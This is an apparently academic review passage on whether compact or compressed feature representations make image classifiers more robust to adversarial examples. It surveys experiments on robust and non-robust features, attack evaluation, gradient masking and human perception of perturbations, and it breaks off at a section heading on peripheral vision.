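# Whether compact feature representations improve the adversarial robustness of neural networks

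## The claim that smaller representations are safer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, although its true class stays the same. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, and then moved the value in that direction by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's numerical scale. This is about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. People still see a panda, but GoogLeNet classified the altered image as a "gibbon" with high confidence, according to the AI company OpenAI's account of the demonstration.

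Such a small change can have a large effect because an image has many pixels. If a unit in the network adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn, and n can be in the thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a classifier that consists of a single weighted sum. Its error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when ε was 0.25, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

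A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels. A neural network does this in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another by weighted sums and a simple nonlinear step. A layer's output numbers are its activations, and each position in the list is a unit. The representation of an image is the vector of activations it produces, usually at the layer before the one that scores the labels. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, this vector has 512 entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a pointed ear, a striped texture, or a faint regularity that has no name. A feature can be spread across several units. Like many other papers, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations.

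To compare networks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and write it as a radius ε in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values per image. The usual ℓ∞ budget on it is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by that amount produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could instead alter a few pixels heavily and leave most of the image alone, so resistance under one norm does not imply resistance under the other.

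Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower the measurement.

Shah, Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness Via Compact Feature Representations*, argued that networks tend to use spurious features that humans ignore, because the space of possible inputs is "grossly overspecified" and human supervision is very sparse. Attackers can exploit these features. They proposed shrinking the representation without harming accuracy on new data, expecting this to remove the spurious features before the perceptually relevant ones. Their own experiments, on pretrained networks with no special training for robustness,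 supported this. A smaller representation also needs less computation. *Less is More* (2021) similarly used feature selection to reduce the influence of fragile features.

### Four steps

The argument has four steps, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Networks use features that humans ignore. This is wrong if wiping those patterns out of the images leaves accuracy where it was, or if people turn out to notice them after all.
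2. Attacks work through those features. Successful perturbations that mainly disturb the patterns people rely on would count against this, and so would a network that leans harder on a spurious feature and is more robust for it.
3. Shrinking the representation discards those features first. If robust accuracy stays flat or falls as the representation shrinks, while clean accuracy holds, then either the order is wrong or the compression has opened a new weakness.
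4. What remains is enough for accuracy. The observation to look for is a drop in clean accuracy at any size small enough to bring a gain in robustness.

Networks that rely on a spurious feature can be more robust. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) describes an experiment that added an artificial link between class and colour to the training and test images of CIFAR-10, and kept the colour in place during the attack. Robust accuracy rose as the link got stronger, and the same happened with lighting instead of colour. The colour is spurious because it has no bearing on the true label, but a tint over a whole image is probably too large a signal for an attacker to reverse within a small budget. Step 2 requires features that people disregard and that an attacker can reverse within the budget, and many features may have only the first property.

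The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Shah and colleagues present as a reasonable expectation without deriving it. A shrinking procedure works from images, labels and activations, and has no access to human perception. If a spurious feature predicts the label on new images as well as an ear or a wheel does, preserving accuracy is no reason to drop the spurious feature first. Step 3 therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that spurious features are individually weaker or take more units to encode.

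Results from toy models (small networks trained on artificial data) are mixed. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that, in a middle range of data sparsity, networks trained on attacked inputs drop more features than networks trained normally. This fits the claim, but the robust training caused the dropping, so it remains unclear whether dropping features would cause robustness. Stevinson and colleagues argue that compression can itself create vulnerability. A network that must encode more features than it has dimensions (superposition) places them in overlapping directions, which lets an attacker alter one feature through the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) likewise reports that vulnerability rises with the number of features per dimension, although the experiment changed the test data along with that number. Shrinking a layer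 may therefore make it drop features or crowd them together, and the claim holds only if it drops them.

### What "compact" can mean

Researchers have called at least six different things compact, compressed or low-dimensional.

- Fewer units. The representation has fewer entries. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, insert a layer of 20 to 100 units in front of the final layer of a classifier with 100 classes.
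- Low rank. The layer keeps its width, but its vectors vary in only a few directions. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, add a training penalty that pushes representations into a low-dimensional linear subspace.
- Sparse activation. Only a few units are non-zero for any one image, though different images may switch on different units.
- Less information about the input. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, add a penalty at every intermediate layer so that it keeps what helps predict the label and sheds redundant information.
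- Tight class clusters. Ranjan, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Network Robustness against Adversarial Attacks with Compact Convolution*, use "compact" for features that stay within a bounded region.
- Fewer or lower-rank weights. This is a property of the network's parameters and leaves the activations out of it. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study weight matrices in which a few rows or a few singular values dominate. Such matrices are easy to prune or to approximate at low rank, and Barsbey and colleagues argue that they also give an attacker a few highly sensitive directions to exploit.

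The number of weights in a network does not determine the size of its representations. One convolutional filter, with a 3-by-3 patch of weights for each of three colours, has 27 weights but produces 1,024 activations when it slides across a padded CIFAR-10 image. A network that maps the image's 3,072 input values to a hidden layer of 4,096 units, and then to a representation of two units, has about 12.6 million weights. Pruning nine tenths of those weights would still leave a representation of two units.

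Width, rank and information can also differ. A layer made of 512 copies of a single unit has width 512 but rank one. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, so 768 units of 32 bits could store it exactly in a quarter of the width. Cluster tightness is meaningful only relative to the distance between clusters, because halving every activation and doubling the final layer's weights packs each class into a smaller region without changing any decision.

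### Telling robustness from a weak attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual test. For an ℓ∞ budget it repeats one update:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

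The loss L is large when the network is wrong about the correct label y. Its gradient ∇ₓL gives the change in loss with each pixel value, α is the step size, and Π returns the result to the ball of radius ε around the original image x. The panda attack is a single step of this kind. More steps can lower accuracy further. Mądry and colleagues report that the same CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

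That network came out of adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels. At each step the trainer runs an attack on the current images and then updates the weights θ on the results, so as to approximate

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where δ is the perturbation. The attack inside the loop has to be a strong one. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a digit classifier on one-step attacks and cut its error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way at large budgets showed no robustness against PGD.

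Mądry and colleagues reported results on network size that cast some doubt on step 4. They trained digit classifiers of increasing size against PGD, and the smallest ones gave every image the same label, though they could learn the task from clean images. They concluded that robust classification needs significantly more capacity than ordinary classification. Capacity here refers to filters and units throughout the network, so a large network with a narrow last layer may well avoid this problem. The results do count against any general rule that smaller networks are safer.

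PGD depends on informative gradients, and a defence can make the gradients uninformative without removing a single adversarial example. The network then appears more robust than it is, a problem called gradient masking. The scale of the final scores can be enough to cause it. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes no decisions, but the computed probability of the predicted class rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD stalls. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

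*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The paper lists several signs of masking: a one-step attack does better than PGD, an attack without access to gradients does better than one with access, or attacks succeed less than 100% of the time even when they may change the image without limit.

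Compression can also cause gradient masking. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so its representations are compact in the sense that few units are active. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested a version that keeps one unit in ten. Tiny changes to the image change which units are kept, so the loss changes in jumps that the gradient doesn't capture. They used an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. It averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations around each point to smooth out the jumps, and followed the average for 100 steps. The defence's claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in combination with adversarial training, was 50.0%. The new attack reduced it to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

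Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to test defences without tailoring the attack to each one. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a third gradient-based attack, and one that only queries the network's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They offer AutoAttack as a minimal test. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all of the original papers had already tried an adaptive attack.

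Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences are "quickly shown to be incorrect". A rise in robust accuracy after compression therefore counts as evidence only if it holds up under an adaptive attack or comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. Such proofs exist, though Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A fall in robust accuracy needs less scrutiny, because each adversarial example found proves that the network can be fooled. The exception is when the larger network was masking its gradients, because compression may then only expose a weakness that network already had.

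## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features in the data

Steps 1 and 2 can be tested by changing the training images. Removing the features that people ignore, or keeping only those features, would show what they contribute to a network trained on the images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attempted both in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their results are the strongest evidence for the first half of the argument, though researchers disagree about how to interpret them.

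### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The framework, loosely based on a toy model by Tsipras and colleagues, has two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

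$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose a linear feature f measures the image along one direction, in which images have standard deviation σ. Scaling f to variance 1 means dividing by σ, so an attacker who can change the image by up to ε in ℓ2 norm can shift f by ε/σ and reduce its correlation with the label from ρ to ρ − ε/σ. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the feature remains useful only if σ is greater than 1. Two features can therefore predict the label equally well on unmodified images, but the one with smaller σ can become useless under an attack that leaves the other useful.

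Ilyas and colleagues define a neural network's features as the activations in the layer before the classifier. Ordinary training rewards useful features, and its loss doesn't depend on whether an attacker could reverse them. They define non-robustness relative to a perturbation budget, without reference to human perception, so human studies have to determine whether people can see a non-robust feature.

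### Rebuilding images from a robust network's representation

Nobody can delete a feature from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). Then they made a new training image from each old one:

1. Compute the robust network's representation g(x) of the original image x, say a horse.
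2. Pick another training image at random, say a truck.
3. Change the truck's pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its representation is close to the horse's. In symbols, minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over the new image x_r.
4. Store the new image under the label "horse".

The new image contains whatever the robust network represents about the horse. Everything else should still come from the truck, which was chosen at random and so carries no information about the label. This is an assumption, because gradient descent may also add other horse-like patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to features outside the robust network.

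They trained a new network on these "robustified" images, with no attacks during training, and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
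| Ordinary, images rebuilt through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Starting from random noise instead of a photograph gave similar results with the robust filter (84.10%, 48.27% and 29.40%). Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also ran 1,000 steps with a different attack loss, searching over step sizes each time. None of these attacks lowered robust accuracy by more than 2%.

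Changing the training images alone can make an ordinarily trained network noticeably more robust. This favours the compression argument, since the rebuilt images contain less information about the originals. But at a budget of 0.5, the new network still has less than a third of the robust accuracy of the network used as the filter. Some of the shortfall comes from the mismatch between rebuilt and real photographs. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 62.49% on unseen rebuilt images and 48.27% on real ones.

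The control result is harder to explain by compression. The ordinary network is also a ResNet-50, so its representation has the same width, and rebuilding images through it also discards whatever the representation doesn't encode. Yet robust accuracy was only 0.82%. Discarding information was therefore not enough by itself. The result depended on which information was discarded, and adversarial training had already determined that before the images were rebuilt. A compression method meant to replace adversarial training would have to discard the same information without its help.

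### Attacked images under the attacker's label

The other construction leaves only non-robust features connected to the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and chose a target class for each training image. They then ran 100 steps of PGD within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make the network classify each image as its target, and stored the attacked image with the target as its label. In one version, the target is drawn at random from all ten classes, so about one image in ten keeps its true label. In the other, the target is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer is labeled "dog". To a person, the training set looks like ordinary photographs with mostly or entirely wrong labels.

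A new network trained on the random version of this set correctly classified 63.3% of the clean, correctly labelled test images, and one trained on the fixed version classified 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the figures were 55% and 44%.

Ilyas and colleagues found the same on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine kinds of animal. With a budget of 3, accuracy was 87.9% in the random version and 64.4% in the fixed one. These figures are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the dataset's 203 ImageNet classes. Unless the test set was balanced, a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%.

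The fixed version is more informative because the visible content favours the wrong answer. The new network was trained on pictures of cats labelled "deer", each with a faint pattern that the original network classifies as a deer, and on pictures of deer labelled "dog". In a clean photograph of a deer, the faint patterns that come with real deer therefore favour "deer", while the visible animal favours "dog". The network gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the next class, which training had paired with the visible animal, for 16.2%.

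When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the outcome reversed. Perturbations of that size seldom change a robust network's prediction, so the images contained little evidence of the target class, and the new network learned to associate the visible animals with the wrong labels. It assigned 5.8% of test images to the correct class and 65.5% to the next class.

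This is good evidence for a large part of step 2. The perturbations from a standard attack contain patterns that predict the target class in unmodified photographs, so they can't just be accidents of the attacked network. The result also helps explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed version, and those that learned more from it were more often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

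The evidence for step 1 is weaker. The experiment shows that a network can learn from such patterns, and even rely on them over visible shapes when the two conflict, but not how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on them. The attack pushes the faint patterns hard towards the target class, which may make them easier to learn than they are in untouched photographs. Adversarial training reached 90.83% clean accuracy while discouraging the use of such features, so a network can probably classify most test images without them, which is encouraging for step 4.

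### Leaks, bugs and wrong labels

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on the paper. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, collected six comments and reported no failed replications. Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, both sceptical at first, reproduced the effect with their own implementations of the relabelling experiment. Nakkiran reproduced it for the fixed version under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and Goh for both versions under ℓ2 attacks.

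Goh worried that robust features might leak into the relabelled data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain the mechanism in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because an attacker can move it by only 0.1. Under random relabelling, half the cats keep the label "cat" and the attack raises their feature to 1.1, while the dogs relabelled "cat" rise to −0.9. The feature now averages 0.1 over images labelled "cat" and −0.1 over images labelled "dog". A linear classifier could learn the feature's correct sign from that slight difference and then classify every clean image correctly. Its accuracy would appear to come from non-robust features, although it came from a robust one.

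The fixed version prevents this leak. Every cat there has the label "dog" and a feature value of 0.9, and every dog has the label "cat" and a value of −0.9, so anything the network learns from the feature will mislead it on clean images. Goh's test in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) gave a lower bound on the leak. According to the Distill overview, leakage contributes a little to the random version's result, and Goh found no evidence that it affects the fixed one. The 43.7% is therefore more reliable than the 63.3%, which may be somewhat inflated.

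Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, challenged the claim in another way by constructing adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks. A new network trained on these examples, labeled with the attack's target classes, doesn't learn to classify real images, so the perturbations contain no useful information about any class. Nakkiran also built a dataset, the "adversarial squares", that has no useful non-robust features. Networks trained on it still become vulnerable to adversarial examples if some labels are wrong or the network overfits.

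Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both findings. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so a network without such faults would still be vulnerable. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, since the examples that do not fool other networks are also the ones other networks cannot learn from.

This concession matters more to the compression argument than the dispute does. Step 2 holds for the perturbations that standard attacks find, but an attacker can use others. Even if a smaller representation removed every useful non-robust feature, the weaknesses that Nakkiran describes could remain, and attackers would exploit those instead. Testing a defence only with perturbations transferred from another network would not reveal these weaknesses, because Nakkiran's examples don't transfer.

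Mislabelled images can teach a network something useful even without an attack. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained networks on images that another network had misclassified, using its wrong answers as labels, and the new networks did better than chance on real test images. Labels that a network had assigned to pictures from an unrelated dataset also worked. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues suggest that a network which calls a horse on green grass a "frog" passes on an often correct link between green backgrounds and frogs. They regard their own relabelling experiment as the same kind of transfer. The comparison fits, but it also means that learning from labels that look wrong does not prove that the features are imperceptible, since a green background is easy to see. The relabelling experiment differs in its small perturbation budget, which limits the useful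 signal to changes of ℓ2 length 0.5.

### Do the features survive a change of training method?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. They compared supervised learning with three methods that use unlabelled images. Contrastive learning trains the network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove added noise. After each kind of training, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the resulting representation and measured its accuracy on the test set.

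Li and colleagues made their non-robust images from unrelated photographs. They changed each photograph, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that an ordinary supervised network's representation of it moved closer to that of a labelled image. To allow for differences between the training methods, they divided each method's accuracy with the non-robust or robustified images by its accuracy with the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust images and 0.791 for robustified ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

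That conclusion is stronger than the results support. In the non-robust images, the visible content is unrelated to the label. Training without labels favors encoding that content over a faint pattern that barely affects how well the network fills in a patch or removes noise. The resulting features give the linear classifier almost no information about the label. The patterns still predict the label on ordinary photographs, so they are useful in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues defined.

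Each training method has its own non-robust features, and this is the result that matters for compression. When Li and colleagues built non-robust images by attacking a contrastive network, contrastive training on them reached 60.02% accuracy, supervised training 18.71%, and masked image modelling 10.09%, which is about chance. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between training methods. The separation isn't complete, though. A perturbation made with the contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, but accuracy fell to 33.20% when Li and colleagues simplified the objective to pushing the attacked image's representation away from the original's.

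A representation without the supervised network's non-robust features was still not robust. Li and colleagues trained all four kinds of network on robustified images and attacked them with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the worst of the four had a robust accuracy of 0.23%. So a network can have little use for the fragile patterns that another network relies on and still be easy to attack. Step 3 must therefore mean that compression removes the compressed network's own fragile features, including any it acquires during compression.

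Li and colleagues also retested the claim that training on robustified data makes networks robust, and they describe the resulting robustness as false. With standard data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), supervised training on robustified CIFAR-10 gave 81.79% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.49% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 12.37% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. PGD had slightly overstated the ℓ∞ robustness, at 14.35%.

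"False" seems too harsh for the supervised case. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 21.85% at the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so most of the robustness they reported remains under the stronger attack, whereas an ordinarily trained network scores 0.0%. Their better-known figure of 48% is for a budget of 0.25. The ℓ∞ figure is lower, but changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.87, well above the budget of 0.5 used to train the filtering network. Li and colleagues are right that the effect is small and depends on the training recipe. Without augmentation, robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget drops to 8.24%.

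### Features that are parts of other features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, questioned the assumption that robust and non-robust features are separate and can be sorted into two datasets. A non-robust feature might respond to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to anything a person would recognise. It might also respond to a small part of something recognisable, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which is always present when the dog is but which an attacker can easily alter. They call features of the second kind entangled with robust ones.

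To tell the two possibilities apart, they combined both constructions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with either random or fixed relabelling, then tested them on images rebuilt through a robust network. If non-robust features were independent artefacts, the rebuilt images wouldn't contain them. The network trained with random relabelling would then be right about 10% of the time, and the one trained with fixed relabelling would be right less often, because visible shapes would lead it to the wrong class.

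On images rebuilt through networks trained with ℓ2 budgets from 1/16 to 1, the network with random relabelling scored between 21.4% and 23.4%, and the network with fixed relabelling scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On a version of Restricted ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the network with fixed relabelling scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. Springer and colleagues report chance on that dataset as 11.1%.

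Because leakage may inflate the random version, the evidence for entanglement on CIFAR-10 rests mainly on a margin of one to four percentage points. Springer and colleagues treat this margin as a lower bound, since visible shapes pull the network away from the right answer. An adversarially trained network isn't perfectly robust (the one Ilyas and colleagues used lost 20 percentage points at the budget it had trained for), so its representation probably includes some non-robust features, and rebuilding an image would copy those too. This could also explain the margin, but the features would then be mixed in the network's representation and not necessarily in the photographs.

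Springer and colleagues also found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong class transfer poorly from an ordinary network and far better from one adversarially trained with a budget of about 1/16. This is consistent with the view that transfer comes from shared non-robust features, because their attacks had a budget of 2. A feature that withstands a change of 1/16 can easily fail under one 32 times as large, so the same feature counts as robust in one setting and non-robust in the other. A compression method therefore can't sort features into two fixed groups, and a representation compact enough to resist attacks at one budget may fail at a larger one.

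A single unit can also mix robust and non-robust signals. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes "contaminated" features, in which a robust, useful signal is added to a useless one that an attacker can change at will. Under the formal definition, the sum is a useful, non-robust feature, even though its useful part is robust. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that such features can't explain their relabelling result, because the attack would change only the useless part. The useful part would then be paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on the images would fail on the clean test set. This seems right as a defence of the experiment, but it doesn't rule out contaminated units in trained networks. Such units make compression difficult because removing one also removes its useful signal.

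### What this means for dropping units

Ilyas and colleagues give a small example in which the data has two coordinates. A classifier that uses only the first is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces a boundary that also depends on the second, non-robust coordinate. Compressing the data by deleting the second coordinate would remove this vulnerability without reducing accuracy.

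They also analyse a case where every direction contributes something. The two classes are Gaussian clouds with opposite means, and an ordinary classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance v. Adversarial training leaves the means alone but acts as though the variance were

$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where 1/λ is near zero for a tiny budget and rises as the budget does. Take two directions with equal means and variances of 1 and 0.01. An ordinary classifier gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.137, and the second direction gets only about nine times the weight. Robust training has turned the fragile direction down a long way and kept it. Deleting the direction would be a cruder change, and would give up whatever the classifier could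 still safely gain from it.

Mixing robust and fragile signals within units is worse for compression than either of these cases. Let r be a robust signal and n a fragile one, and suppose one unit computes r + n and another r − n. Removing either unit leaves one that still combines r and n, so an attacker can still use n. Adding the two units cancels n and leaves 2r. A method that can combine units before discarding any could therefore succeed where one that only drops units must fail, provided it can tell which combination to keep. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to which combination is robust, because n also predicts the label.

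If the fragile pattern is part of the robust one, as a whisker is part of a cat's face, there may be no linear combination that removes it, and the layers before the representation would have to change. A layer with too few dimensions for its features may add further mixing, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* attributes the vulnerability to this kind of mixing. Springer and colleagues measured the accuracy of whole networks, not the content of individual units, so their results make mixing within units plausible but do not show how common it is. Where it does occur, the number of units a method removes is a poor measure of how much of the fragile signal is gone.

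## What human observers ignore and what they notice

Step 1 is a claim about people as well as networks, and researchers have tested it on human subjects. Their experiments show that attacks on networks affect human judgements, but far more weakly than they affect networks. They also show that networks ignore many things people notice, which is a problem for any method that works by discarding information.

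### Small effects on people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns that cut visual processing short. After each image, participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The adversarial perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 32 brightness steps out of 255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and were designed to make ten networks at once choose the wrong label. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. Flipping preserves a perturbation's size and general look, but the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the predictions of two further networks.

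Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 were less accurate on attacked images than on the controls. The same was true of 16 of 24 people for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, with perturbations of 40 brightness steps, neither label was correct. For example, the image might be an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People chose the attack's target more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than degrade the picture.

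*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for apparently the same data, since the numbers of participants match. The attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval). When about 50 other people classified cats and dogs with no time limit, they made errors on 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of controls. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that such large perturbations may simply hide important parts of the image.

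They therefore ran three experiments with perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 brightness steps, unlimited viewing time and nearly 400 people in each. Every trial showed two versions of one photograph. In one experiment, the photograph might be of an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to say which looked more like a cat. At two brightness steps, people chose the version perturbed towards the category they were asked about on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose that version on 85.3%. People may have leaned slightly towards it on every trial, or had a clear impression on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest.

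This bias is much weaker than a reversed classification. If a viewer's evidence for "omelette" exceeds the evidence for "cat" by a margin m, and the attack reduces that margin by d, a viewer naming a single picture changes the answer only if d is larger than m. When the viewer compares two versions of the same omelette, m cancels out, so even a tiny d can change the choice. In an attacked network d exceeds m, whereas in people d is above zero but usually far below m. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors in naming single attacked images, even at 16 brightness steps.

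Step 1 therefore holds if "ignore" means that people give the patterns too little weight to change the label, but not if it means that the patterns have no effect on people. The first, weaker meaning is enough for robustness, and it suggests that a network could imitate people by giving fragile features less weight, as adversarial training does in the Gaussian example above, without deleting them.

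How far people agree with networks also depends on the images and answer choices they are given. According to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people can anticipate the labels that machines give to a wide range of adversarial images, including patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this, reporting weak agreement that dropped to near chance after controls for the choice of images and response options. It attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour. Many of these images were not faintly altered photographs, so the dispute has limited bearing on step 1.

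### Changes of the same size can look very different

The norm of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether people notice it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations made with different networks at the same ℓ2 budgets. Online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The largest budget was 30, or about 20 of 255 brightness steps per color value if spread evenly over the image.

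Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly changed people's answers. With perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Still, disrupting people's answers took about twice as large a perturbation as disrupting a similar robust network's answers to the same degree.

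Attacks on the ordinary network thus change patterns that people mostly ignore, as steps 1 and 2 require, while attacks on the robust network change patterns that people use. An image that most viewers call a cat has arguably become a picture of a cat, in which case a classifier that kept its old answer would be wrong.

Even perturbations within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 are sometimes visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people tried to detect perturbations, and the survey's example of a highly perturbed image was changed by 8/255. People detect perturbations more easily than they are misled by them, so they can notice a change and still give the image the same label.

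### What peripheral vision discards

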